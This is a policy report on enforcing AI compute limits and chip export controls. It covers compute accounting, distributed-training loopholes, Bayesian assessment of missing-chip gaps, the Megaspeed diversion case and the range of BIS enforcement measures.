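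For a treaty that limits AI training, the chip-hour (one chip running for one hour) is a better unit than the chip. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of "compute accounting" in which a data centre logs what its chips did and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. All of a missing chip's hours count as unexplained. By the figures in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, 500 H100s would reach its limit of 10²⁴ operations in 24 days.

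Small gaps matter more with distributed training, which spreads one run over many sites. Groups of chips work separately and periodically exchange compressed updates over ordinary internet connections. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* simulates a developer that keeps each group below the size that must be registered under the draft treaty, and finds that it could still exceed every existing or proposed limit on training. Because efficiency falls as the number of sites grows, the hardware would cost less than $2 million at the treaty's limit but billions of dollars at 10²⁶ operations, the level at which California's AI law applies.

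The simulation's largest scenarios involve thousands of sites, but its efficiency estimates are extrapolated from experiments with no more than 16 copies of a model. It also assumes that the developer can keep going for up to two years, although every extra month gives employees more time to talk and inspectors more time to visit. The conclusion about lower limits is more secure because it requires much less extrapolation.

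A registry could miss a useful amount of computing power if small numbers of chips went missing from many sites and each gap were within the normal range for its site. Chips that were never registered would not produce a gap at all. The paper still rates chip tracking among the best countermeasures, because a distributed run needs extra chips. It considers monitoring internet traffic much less promising, because the run's exchanges are small and easy to disguise.

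Searching for hidden sites afterwards is a poor substitute for keeping track of the chips. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) calculates how many inspections a year would be needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden site within two years if someone were carrying out a run of 10²⁵ operations.

| Chips at each hidden site | Inspections a year if every visit to a hidden site succeeds | If half of such visits succeed |
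|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24,112 | 48,224 |
| 128 | 8,239 | 23,464 |
| 2,048 | 329 | 1,525 |

BIS made about 1,400 end-use checks in fiscal year 2024, covering all kinds of goods. With that many checks, it could perhaps have found one of the largest sites in the table, but finding the smallest would have required an inspectorate the size of the US workplace safety inspectorate, which makes roughly 30,000 visits a year. Larger runs are easier to find because they need more sites. For a run of 10²⁷ operations, 267 visits a year would be enough even with only 16 chips at each site, provided every visit succeeded.

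Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning. They divide enforcement into keeping registered chips from being misused, keeping new chips from escaping registration, and finding chips that are already hidden. As smaller amounts of computing power come to matter, they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. This is less worrying for export controls, because chips lose much of their value to a smuggler who has to scatter them over hundreds of sites.

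### Where the missing chips might be

Unexplained chips are too common to be suspicious in themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners, most of whom have presumably done nothing wrong.

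A regulator with legal powers can do better than researchers who have only public sources. The table lists eight explanations for missing chips, roughly in the order an investigator can check them.

| Explanation | Evidence that would confirm it | Evidence that would exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Late or mistaken records | The original delivery note or transfer form contradicts the entry, and the chips are where the corrected entry puts them | Papers from the seller and the carrier agree with the entry |
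| Transit | The carrier and customs can identify the shipment, and it arrives | The carrier has delivered it already or has no record of it |
| Storage | An inspector finds the serial numbers in a storeroom and tests some of the chips | A search of every storeroom finds nothing |
| Failure and repair | Fault logs precede the removal, and the repairer confirms the serial numbers | The repairer never received the chips, or they worked normally until they vanished |
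| Unreported resale | The buyer confirms the purchase, a payment matches it, and the chips answer a challenge at the buyer's site | The named buyer denies it, and bank records show no payment |
| Theft | Door logs or camera footage show it, and the operator told the police and its insurer promptly | Managers approved the removal |
| Diversion abroad | The serial numbers turn up in a forbidden country, or export papers lead there | Every missing chip answers a signed challenge from a permitted place |
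| Undeclared facility | A lease, a power contract or an employee leads to the site, and the chips are there | Inspectors find all the chips somewhere else |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. A thief may sell stolen chips to a smuggler, and an operator may resell chips to a buyer who looks honest but sends them to China. An investigator who has confirmed an unreported resale still has to find out what the buyer did with the chips.

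At the invented site, innocent explanations account for most of the gap. The company recorded its last delivery when the seller shipped it, and 20 of the servers, with 160 chips, were still in customs on the day of the count. Another 12 servers, with 96 chips, are in a rented storeroom that nobody visited. A repairer confirms having 44 single GPUs whose removal the technicians forgot to record. These add up to 300 chips, which leaves 200 missing, or 25 complete servers.

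Shipments under way when the law changed need particular care. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule includes a conditional 30-day exception for goods already en route. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) gives the deadline as 21 December 2026. A server that left for Malaysia without a licence on 18 November and arrived in early December may therefore have been exported lawfully, but one that left a week later would have needed a licence unless the buyer was American.

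Repairs could plausibly have explained more. Fist and Grunewald's estimate that 5% of chips fail each year implies about 970 failures a year at a site this size. If each repair takes six weeks, about 110 chips will be away at any time. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Meta reported 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s, or about 17 a year for every 100 GPUs. At that rate, almost 390 chips could be away at once, though this is an upper estimate because technicians can fix some hardware failures without sending a GPU away. An operator who attributes all 500 missing chips to repairs would need to show repair records.

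For the last 25 servers, the investigator can turn to the company's own business records. Ansari points out that cloud companies already record chip-hours, the types of accelerator allocated and power draw for billing and fraud detection. In the example, the billing system shows that all 25 servers earned money until the night of 14 August and none did afterwards. Neither random clerical errors nor breakdowns would cluster like this. The electricity company's meter records, which the cloud company cannot edit, also show a drop of about 250 kilowatts that night, which is what 25 H100 servers draw at full load.

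The servers therefore left in a single operation, so the investigator can ask for one night's door logs, camera footage and lorry bookings instead of a year's. The date also matters because 200 H100s could have completed two training runs at the draft treaty's limit between mid-August and the end of December.

Theft would fit this pattern, and thieves have plenty of motive. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of B300 chips. But an operator who loses 25 working servers will usually notice within hours, because customers complain and revenue stops. If the company first mentions a theft four months later, when the inspector asks about the gap, its account deserves little trust without a police report from August.

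An undeclared facility is the hardest explanation to rule out, because an empty rack in one building does not show what is in another. Power data may help identify an address to visit, but Ansari notes that no published study has measured how often power monitoring misclassifies other work as AI training.

### When there are too many chips

A count can also come out higher than the records, which makes the inventory difference negative. This matters because the extra chips came from somewhere, and another site may be short of them. Operators and officials may be tempted to ignore the surplus because nothing is missing from the site being counted.

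Most surpluses probably have ordinary causes. A delivery may arrive before its paperwork, or a repairer may send a replacement with a new serial number that nobody registers. A customer may also keep its own servers in the operator's building. In each case there will be a delivery note, a repair order or a contract, and the serial numbers will be traceable to a lawful sale.

One troubling cause of a surplus is borrowing. If a company moves 25 servers from one site to another before an inspection, the second site may show 200 extra chips that are gone a week later. The extra chips can also be smuggled ones that the operator bought cheaply, perhaps without knowing their history. An inspector can look up the last recorded holder of each extra chip in a central registry and ask when it left that holder's possession.

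The accounts should list surpluses and shortages separately, because surpluses would otherwise offset shortages in the total. An operator who voluntarily reports a surplus should be able to correct the record without much trouble, because a heavy penalty would encourage staff to hide the extra chips.

### How much does a gap prove?

A gap that remains after these checks is weak evidence of diversion on its own, because bad records are more common than diversion. Suppose 20 of 1,000 operators (2%) are diverting chips, and the regulator flags any operator that cannot explain a large gap by the deadline. Suppose also that this flags 80% of the diverters (the others have falsified their removals) and 10% of the honest operators (those with messy records).

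The regulator will then flag 114 operators, of which 16 (14%) are diverting chips and 98 are honest. An official who assumed every flagged operator was diverting chips would be wrong about six times out of seven.

Suppose the operator says that it sent the missing servers for repair, but the repair firm it names knows nothing about them. Assume this would happen with 60% of the flagged diverters and 3% of the flagged honest operators, whose staff may have written down the wrong firm. This result is therefore 20 times more likely if the operator is diverting chips. It would occur with about 10 of the 16 flagged diverters and 3 of the 98 flagged honest operators, so the probability of diversion rises to 77%.

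The general rule, Bayes' theorem, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of diversion before any evidence are 2 to 98. The flag is eight times more likely for a diverter (80% versus 10%), so the odds become 16 to 98. Multiplying by 20 for the second finding gives 320 to 98, or a 77% probability of diversion. The result depends heavily on the starting figure, called the prior.

| Share of operators diverting chips | Probability after the flag | Probability after the second finding |
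|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 45% |
| 2% | 14% | 77% |
| 6% | 34% | 91% |
| 20% | 67% | 98% |

Nobody knows the true share. Epoch AI's total of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents in public allegations would be about 1.5% of the 20.2 million chips in its worldwide estimate. AIAIAI.FYI reports a much higher figure from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, which says more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. At about 1.25 kilowatts per H100, that is roughly 1.2 million chips, or 6%. These comparisons are crude because the estimates use different units and dates, and a few large smugglers can account for many chips. They suggest that 2% is a reasonable figure for an example, but not a sound basis for a decision about a particular company.

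An official can choose a better prior by looking at similar operators. A new reseller with an unknown owner belongs in a riskier group than a university, even if both have lost the same number of chips. The prior should also change with the market. When Chinese companies find it harder to rent computing power abroad, smuggled hardware becomes more valuable and more people are tempted to supply it. But the official must not count the same fact twice. If they chose a high prior because of a company's odd ownership, they cannot count that ownership again later as separate evidence.

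The same mistake is easy to make with technical evidence. Chips that have left a building will be missing from the count, stop responding to landmark servers and stop drawing power. These three findings together are hardly stronger evidence than one alone, because an honest operator that moved its servers to a storeroom without recording it would produce all three. An investigator who multiplied the odds three times would overstate the evidence. The repairer's denial adds much more because it comes from another company and would be surprising if the operator's story were true.

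An investigator should look just as hard for evidence that reduces suspicion. Suppose the repairer has the 25 servers and can show when they arrived. If that is 20 times more likely for an honest operator than for a diverter, the probability of diversion falls from 14% to less than 1%. Failing to find the serial numbers in Chinese documents would barely change that probability, because few smuggled chips leave such a trace.

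For a regulator with a limited budget, reducing false alarms is more valuable than catching every diverter. Flagging all 20 diverters in the example instead of 16 would raise the probability that a flagged operator was diverting chips only from 14% to 17%. Using better records to cut the share of honest operators flagged from 10% to 1% would raise it from 14% to 62%. Giving operators a few weeks to search their storerooms and call their repairers may achieve much of this reduction at little cost, though a diverter can use the same weeks to invent a story. Asking for the serial numbers and documents on the first day would make that harder.

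Even at 77%, roughly one in four operators in this position would be honest. Whether 77% is enough to act on depends on how much the action would harm an innocent company and how much damage a delay could do. The figure also doesn't show who moved the chips. A warehouse manager who stole 25 servers and forged the repair order would leave the same paperwork as a company that had planned the diversion.

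## The Megaspeed case

Customs records list about 136,000 Nvidia GPUs for Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny over possible diversion, but visitors to its sites found far fewer. The gap is hundreds of times larger than the 200 GPUs missing from the invented site. On 8 December 2026, American prosecutors alleged that a group of smugglers had sent servers to China on the company's behalf.

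The public evidence consists of records (documents and official statements about what an agency did), allegations (criminal charges and reports based on unnamed sources) and denials by the companies. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

### From computer games to AI chips

Megaspeed used to be 7Road International, part of a Chinese games business with state ties, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. It split off in 2023 and set up a Malaysian subsidiary, which soon bought nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia's most advanced products. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* found in trade records that most of these chips came from the American branch of a Chinese company that the US had sanctioned for supplying the Chinese military. The description fits Aivres, Inspur's American affiliate.

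Megaspeed's ownership since the split is disputed. Tom's Hardware reports that the New York Times traced it to shell firms run from Shanghai. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit trade, says only that the ultimate owners may have ties to China. Nvidia denies that Megaspeed has any Chinese shareholders.

If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was in China, many of the sales may have been unlawful even if every chip is still in Malaysia.

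Megaspeed's main known customer is Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. Megaspeed leases Nvidia capacity to Alibaba at many of its sites in Southeast Asia, according to Crypto News Navigator, citing a Bloomberg investigation from late 2025. US rules allowed such rentals at the time, as Thairath Online points out, so they are not evidence of smuggling.

Alibaba was apparently a lender too. *Nvidia* (Dubitsky, 2026), a commentary hostile to the chipmaker, credits the Financial Times with confirming that Alibaba's Singapore arm lent money to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Speedmatrix pledged its entire business as security. If the loan papers list serial numbers, as the financing record for the Shanghai rack did, investigators could use the papers as an inventory that Nvidia did not compile.

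### The two sides of the account

Using customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia, Bloomberg counted at least 136,000 GPUs, worth $4.6 billion, from Megaspeed's launch in 2023 to November 2025. The two figures are consistent, since they imply an ordinary price of about $34,000 per GPU. More than half of the GPUs, or over 68,000, were Blackwell chips. Bloomberg reported that site visits had found only a few thousand of these. Epoch AI summarises the shortfall in the Malaysian data centres as tens of thousands of chips.

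If 60,000 Blackwell chips are missing and each performs like a B200, their combined TPP is about 2.2 billion, or 180 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule on rentals. Even if that count is much too high, a serious amount of computing power would still be missing.

Still, subtracting one figure from the other doesn't give a proper inventory difference. A chip that entered Malaysia and later moved to an Indonesian site could appear in both countries' import data. The visits may have missed some sites, and they took place on particular days, while deliveries continued. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed received at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, a Blackwell product, in November 2025 alone. If the total includes that delivery but the visits came earlier, it would explain more than a quarter of the 60,000.

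### Crates in Malaysia and racks in Indonesia

US inspectors visited Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre in late 2024 and reportedly found Nvidia servers and GPUs still sealed in their crates. This could mean that the building was not ready or that the equipment was going to be smuggled elsewhere. American officials then raised the matter with their counterparts in Singapore and Malaysia.

In June 2025 American officials checked Megaspeed in person in Singapore with local law enforcement, according to the official statement summarised in CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The customs data place the hardware in Malaysia and Indonesia, so the Singapore visit was probably more useful for examining the company's papers than for counting its chips. Singapore's police have confirmed an investigation into possible breaches of local law without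 naming the offence. Malaysia's trade ministry said in November 2026 that it was working with both countries to strengthen safeguards against chip smuggling, but this was not a finding about Megaspeed.

Indonesian police searched the premises of Megaspeed's local subsidiary in early 2026 at the request of the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). They found server racks but no GPUs, and the racks appeared never to have been unpacked or used, according to a senior Indonesian official cited in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026). The official spoke anonymously and the police would not comment, so the account is an allegation.

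It is also unclear how much the police should have expected to find. Soeriaatmadja describes the premises as an office. Megaspeed uses another firm's office in South Jakarta and rents data-centre space in an industrial estate outside the city, so finding no GPUs in an office would be unremarkable. If customs papers show that GPUs went to the rented data-centre space, unused racks there would be much harder to explain.

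The same official alleged that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had probably gone to Indonesia, and that investigators believed much of it had continued to China, possibly by private jet. A complete eight-GPU Blackwell server weighs around 140 kg, so 60,000 GPUs in these servers would weigh about 1,000 tonnes. Private jets could have carried some of that, or more if someone had removed the GPU boards first. Cargo flights or ships are more plausible for the whole quantity, and they leave more paperwork.

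### Nvidia's checks and Megaspeed's reply

Nvidia's statements about Megaspeed are hard to reconcile. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its stock checks had found nothing missing. It also said that US officials, when asked, had told it that it did not have to drop the customer. But in November 2026 a spokesman said Nvidia had banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. Both statements appear in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026).

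US authorities also date the ban to June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Lawyer Says He Told Huang Right Away About Megaspeed Sales Block* (2026) puts it in October, but June has better support.

Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had cut Megaspeed off because it would not open some boxes (Forlini, 2026, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes*). Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, reportedly gave a White House official a different reason for the break in the summer of 2026: bad publicity about one of Megaspeed's executives. If the June date is right, Nvidia had a specific and serious warning five months before it said publicly that nothing was missing.

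The ban did not stop deliveries either, as the 17,544 GB300s arrived about five months after it began. Nvidia says that the Commerce Department has since let it send Megaspeed parts and replacement components, but the GB300s were almost certainly not spare parts. They were worth $787 million, or about $45,000 each, and would fill almost 244 of the 72-GPU racks. If Nvidia kept to its ban, other companies must have supplied them.

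In December 2025 Nvidia said it had checked further warehouses that held the missing hardware, but did not say how many chips they contained. It had told the US government that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment to Bloomberg on the discrepancy. Megaspeed's largest landlord has since dropped it as a tenant.

Bloomberg also found that when Nvidia told US officials how many chips hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, its count was 50,000 too low. An honest inspector using that count could have failed to notice that 50,000 chips were missing.

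Nvidia was a poor choice to be the only checker. It had profited from the sales, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had ties to Megaspeed's former managing director, Alice Huang (no relation). US officials suspect her of passing information to Beijing, and China denies the espionage claims. This doesn't prove that Nvidia's checks were dishonest, but someone else has to repeat them.

Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections and takes export control laws seriously. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Its claim of cooperation does not strictly contradict Huang's testimony, because Megaspeed could have admitted government inspectors and refused Nvidia's.

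A census that the company pays for will be persuasive only if the law firm builds its list from the sellers' records and gives the serial numbers of the chips it found.

### From inquiry to indictment

The Commerce Department began examining Megaspeed in 2024 after its monitoring raised concerns, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Commerce later suspended its inquiry. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the inquiry had stopped after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to a request from the Justice Department.

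Both accounts may be true. Prosecutors often ask other agencies to hold off so that they don't disturb witnesses or evidence. But Teter did contact senior officials. In late summer 2025 he called Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, to ask whether the bureau had been involved in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. The dates on the Justice Department's request and Commerce's reply would show the order of events.

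Prosecutors also sent Nvidia subpoenas for information about Megaspeed and the alleged diversion of Supermicro servers, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe*. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six affiliates to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Sellers who screen orders need every affiliate's name, because the Malaysian purchases went through Speedmatrix and a search for "Megaspeed" might miss them.

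At the Senate hearing ten days later, Huang said that diversion probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, demanded that Nvidia preserve all related documents (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

Huang told House investigators on 1 December that he learned of the sales ban "quite a bit later". Teter said under oath the next day that he had told Huang "right away", according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026). The conflict matters because, if Nvidia sold any of the later hardware to Megaspeed's suppliers, its liability could depend on who at the company knew of the warning signs, and when.

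The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced the 8 December charges, which added Shuwei Shao, a Chinese citizen, to the case against Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw and his colleague Ruei-Tsang Chang. Prosecutors allege that Shao financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers, coordinated their shipment to China and used his own companies to hide who was buying them. Some of the customers allegedly had ties to the Chinese military. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial, while Chang and Shao are fugitives.

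This is apparently the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*. The charges do not accuse Nvidia or Huang. The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law, according to Scribner (2026), in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*.

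### Which explanations fit

The indictment makes diversion much more plausible, but it does not explain the gap in the customs figures. The charges concern more than 1,000 servers, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). At eight GPUs each, 1,000 servers would hold 8,000 GPUs, a small part of the shortfall. If Shao ordered the servers through his own companies to hide Megaspeed's role, they may never have been recorded under Megaspeed's name, and their GPUs could be in addition to the missing chips.

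Repairs can be dismissed as an innocent explanation for the missing chips. At the failure rate and repair time assumed for the hypothetical site, only about 800 of 136,000 GPUs would be away for repair at once. Large-scale theft is also unlikely, since Megaspeed has not publicly reported any and could hardly overlook the loss of thousands of servers.

Storage is the best innocent explanation, and the crates of late 2024 and Nvidia's remark about warehouses support it. But long storage is harder to explain, because chips lose value every month and Megaspeed kept importing more. A delay in getting electricity could explain full warehouses for a few months, but an honest company would then have power contracts and construction schedules to prove it, and good reason to open its boxes for inspection.

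Double counting could also shrink the gap considerably. If the official is right that most of the hardware went to Indonesia, many chips that first entered Malaysia may appear twice in Bloomberg's total. A smaller gap would still not make the company look innocent, because the police reported no GPUs in Indonesia.

Megaspeed rents space from other operators, and some of its chips may also be running for Alibaba at undeclared sites in Southeast Asia that neither Nvidia nor US inspectors visited. This arrangement would have been lawful for much of the period if Megaspeed's ownership was as Nvidia describes it. Alibaba could confirm the arrangement from its own rental records.

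The allegations of diversion may not all be independent. The FBI requested the Indonesian search and also worked on the indictment, so the official in Jakarta may only have been repeating what American investigators suspected. The trade data and the landlords' statements come from other sources and should be weighed separately. Together, the evidence makes it likely that some of Megaspeed's hardware reached China, but it is not enough to estimate reliably how much.

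### Evidence that could settle it

To compile a complete list, Nvidia, Aivres and the other sellers would first have to combine their shipping records by serial number, including orders through Shao's companies, and remove duplicates. Inspectors could then visit every site and warehouse, have each working chip answer a signed challenge, and power up a sample of those in boxes. If they found nearly all the serial numbers, that would disprove the allegation of mass diversion, regardless of what happened to the servers in the indictment.

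If the chips did not turn up, investigators could check export records next. Any lawful transfer from Malaysia to Indonesia since July 2025 should have a Malaysian permit. Airway bills and Indonesian export declarations could show whether the goods went beyond Indonesia. Finding Megaspeed's serial numbers on working machines in China would prove that those chips had been diverted, but not who sent them.

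Even a perfect count of the chips would not show whether Megaspeed had a Chinese parent. Establishing ownership requires separate evidence, such as share registers, loan agreements and the source of the money for the first purchases.

### How long it took

The last column of the table counts from December 2024, as the exact date of the first inspection is not public.

| Date | Event | Kind of statement | Months since the inspection |
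|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | US inspectors reportedly see sealed crates in Malaysia | Allegation | 0 |
| June 2025 | Officials visit Megaspeed in Singapore | Record | 6 |
| June 2025 | Nvidia bans sales | Record, with one conflicting date | 6 |
| November 2025 | At least 17,544 GB300s reach Megaspeed | Record | 11 |
| November and December 2025 | Nvidia reports that its checks found no diversion | Denial | 11–12 |
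| Early 2026 | Indonesian police find racks without GPUs | Allegation | About 14 |
| 12 November 2026 | CNA reports Megaspeed's plan for a census | Denial | 23 |
| 23 November 2026 | Commerce puts Megaspeed on the Entity List | Record | 23 |
| 8 December 2026 | Prosecutors announce charges involving Megaspeed | Allegation | 24 |

Criminal cases are slow because prosecutors have to prove who did what. Checking the stock against records requires much less proof and could have started with the crates. If the inspectors had recorded the serial numbers and returned three months later, they would have known whether those machines were running, still in storage or gone. Nvidia began shipping Blackwell systems in quantity only around the end of 2024, so more than half of Megaspeed's known imports probably arrived after the inspection.

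Officials could also have compared Megaspeed's chip imports with its electricity supply early on, by asking its landlords each quarter how much power it had contracted. Journalists obtained the import data without any legal powers. Running 136,000 GPUs, half of them Blackwell, takes roughly 200 megawatts before cooling. The comparison would have shown how many chips could not have been in use, though not where they were.

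The clearest missed opportunity was the GB300 delivery. Nvidia's ban was an internal decision, and other sellers either did not know of it or ignored it. If each seller had been required to check the buyer against a shared registry before shipping, the check would have flagged the order while the racks were still in the supplier's warehouse, and officials could have asked Megaspeed to open the boxes it already had before it received more.

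## The responses available, from a query to prosecution

A joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) dates the request for Nvidia's records on Megaspeed to May 2025. A month later, agents visited Megaspeed in Singapore and interviewed Alice Huang. The Entity List entry came 17 months after that visit. US law offered several measures in between, some of which take only days.

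Most of these measures rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS issues under the act. Losing track of a chip is not in itself an offence under the act, so BIS can punish someone only if it connects the missing chip to a breach, such as an unlicensed transfer, a false statement or a failure to keep required records.

### Questions, corrections and warnings

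The regulations require the parties to an export to keep their records for five years and produce them when BIS asks. BIS can ask without proof of a breach, so a large inventory difference is reason enough. If an American company refuses, BIS can issue a subpoena. A foreign operator with no American office may be able to ignore a subpoena, but BIS can refuse its next licence, which is often the stronger threat.

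If a clerk enters a delivery twice, the natural response would be an order to correct the record. BIS's enforcement guidelines do not list such an order, but exporters must already correct their export declarations when they discover an error, and BIS could write a similar duty into a licence. A chip registry would need its own rule, which should keep the old entry visible beside the new one. Otherwise, a diverter could use corrections to hide a diversion.

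The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also send a warning letter. Its guidelines, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766*, let officials do this when a violation "may have occurred" but does not deserve a fine. BIS does not formally decide in the letter whether the company broke the law, which leaves little to appeal. But it considers earlier warning letters when it sets a later penalty, so a company that thinks a letter is mistaken has good reason to dispute it in writing at the time.

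BIS can require an outside audit as part of a settlement. By then the investigation is over, and an audit that starts years after the chips vanished is unlikely to find them. To audit a company that it has not caught breaking the rules, BIS would have to make the audit a condition of a licence. That would be more useful for tracking chips, because the auditor could count them sooner, when missing ones are easier to trace.

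### Stopping the next shipment

To stop a delivery, BIS agents and customs officers can detain suspicious goods at an American port. BIS can also send an exporter an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on sales of a certain product or to a certain customer. The US government used this power in April 2025 to halt Nvidia's sales of its H20 chip to China. In a milder "red flag" letter, BIS warns a seller about a customer without forbidding the sale. Both kinds of letter are quick, but BIS can send them only to sellers it knows about.

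BIS can revise, suspend or revoke a buyer's existing licence in response to an apparent violation, which the guidelines define to include a possible violation. The licence holder can appeal to the head of BIS within 45 days. BIS could also add a condition to the licence, such as allowing the buyer to receive its next 64 servers only after an inspector has counted the last 64.

Breaking a licence condition is a violation even if no goods are diverted. *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (Edwards, 2026) describes the case of Teledyne FLIR, a maker of thermal cameras. One of its affiliates had a licence to demonstrate products in China but allegedly failed to keep the required records, including the model or serial number of each item. The company settled this and other charges for $1 million. A similar condition on chip licences would let BIS act on missing records without first proving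 where the chips went.

A temporary denial order can remove all of a company's export privileges to prevent an imminent or ongoing violation, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*. Officials issue it without hearing the company first, for up to 180 days. They can usually renew it for another 180 days, or for a year if violations appear to form a pattern.

The order also forbids everyone else to take part in an export transaction with the company. That makes it much stronger than Nvidia's private ban on Megaspeed, which did not bind other sellers. If BIS had issued a denial order in summer 2025, the November delivery of GB300s would have been unlawful no matter who supplied them. Sealed crates alone might not have justified an order, but the company's refusal to open them would have been better evidence.

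### The Entity List and licensing for whole countries

An Entity List entry has no expiry date. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) cites the parts of the 2018 act that let BIS list, without first seeking public comment, foreign persons it considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. The regulations require "specific and articulable facts", but these need only show a significant risk. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule on Megaspeed does not say that any diversion occurred.

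*Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) describes Megaspeed's blacklisting as barring the company from American-made semiconductors. Sellers can still apply for a licence, but officials will presume that it should be refused. The licence requirement covers everything subject to US export rules, including ordinary parts such as cables.

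A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, decides who goes on the list. It can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. A listed company can petition the committee but has little chance in court, because the 2018 act exempts these decisions from most of the usual judicial review.

BIS had to name each Megaspeed company separately. A 2025 rule would have extended Entity List restrictions automatically to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but BIS has suspended it until 10 January 2027. Until then, a smuggler can set up a new subsidiary faster than the committee can list it. Listing a company also does nothing about the chips it already has.

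Licensing for a whole country is the broadest measure and requires no evidence against any particular buyer. The November 2026 requirement for Malaysia and four other countries covers even non-American companies with perfect records. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens Entity List entries and temporary export bans for people and companies involved in evading the rule. Using these two measures first would make more sense, since they fall on the suspects.

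The table compares the main measures. The speeds are rough, and a complicated case can take much longer.

| Measure | Speed | Who bears the burden | Can officials undo it? | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for records | Days to weeks | Staff who find the documents | Yes, by withdrawing it | Negotiate its scope, or contest a subpoena in court |
| Order to correct | Weeks | Whoever keeps the record | Yes, with another correction | Show that the original entry was right |
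| Warning letter | Months | The recipient | BIS can revisit the case, but the letter stays in its files | Reply in writing |
| Mandatory audit | A year or more | The company, which pays the auditor | Yes | Refuse the settlement and fight the case |
| Hold on shipments | Hours to days | Buyer and seller | Yes, but nobody refunds the lost time | Give BIS the missing evidence, or apply for a licence |
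| New licence condition | Days to weeks | Licence holder and its customers | Yes | Appeal to the head of BIS |
| Civil penalty | Often years | The company and its shareholders | Rarely after a settlement | Hearing before an administrative law judge |
| Temporary denial order | Days | The company and its trading partners | Yes, and it lapses unless BIS renews it | Appeal to an administrative law judge |
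| Entity List entry | Weeks to months | The company, its customers and its suppliers | Yes, by unanimous vote | Petition the committee |
| Seizure | Hours, once agents find the goods | Owner and lenders | Yes, until the government sells or destroys the goods | Claim in court |
| Prosecution | Years | The defendants | Prosecutors can drop charges, but the damage to reputations remains | Trial and appeal |
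| Licensing for a country | Months to draft, then immediate | Most buyers in the country | Yes, with a new rule | Public comments and diplomacy |

### How BIS sets a penalty

The maximum civil penalty for each violation is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The dollar figure dates from January 2025. Federal agencies normally raise it every year for inflation, but according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, a government shutdown prevented publication of the price data needed for the 2026 adjustment.

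For settlements, BIS bases the starting penalty on whether the company reported the violation itself and whether the case is "egregious", meaning particularly serious. Suppose the cloud company with the unexplained gap sold its 25 missing servers, containing 200 H100s, to a Chinese buyer for $6 million in one unlicensed transaction. The maximum base penalties would be as follows.

| | Not egregious | Egregious |
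|---|---|---|
| The company reports it voluntarily | $3 million | $6 million |
| BIS learns of it another way | $6 million | $12 million |

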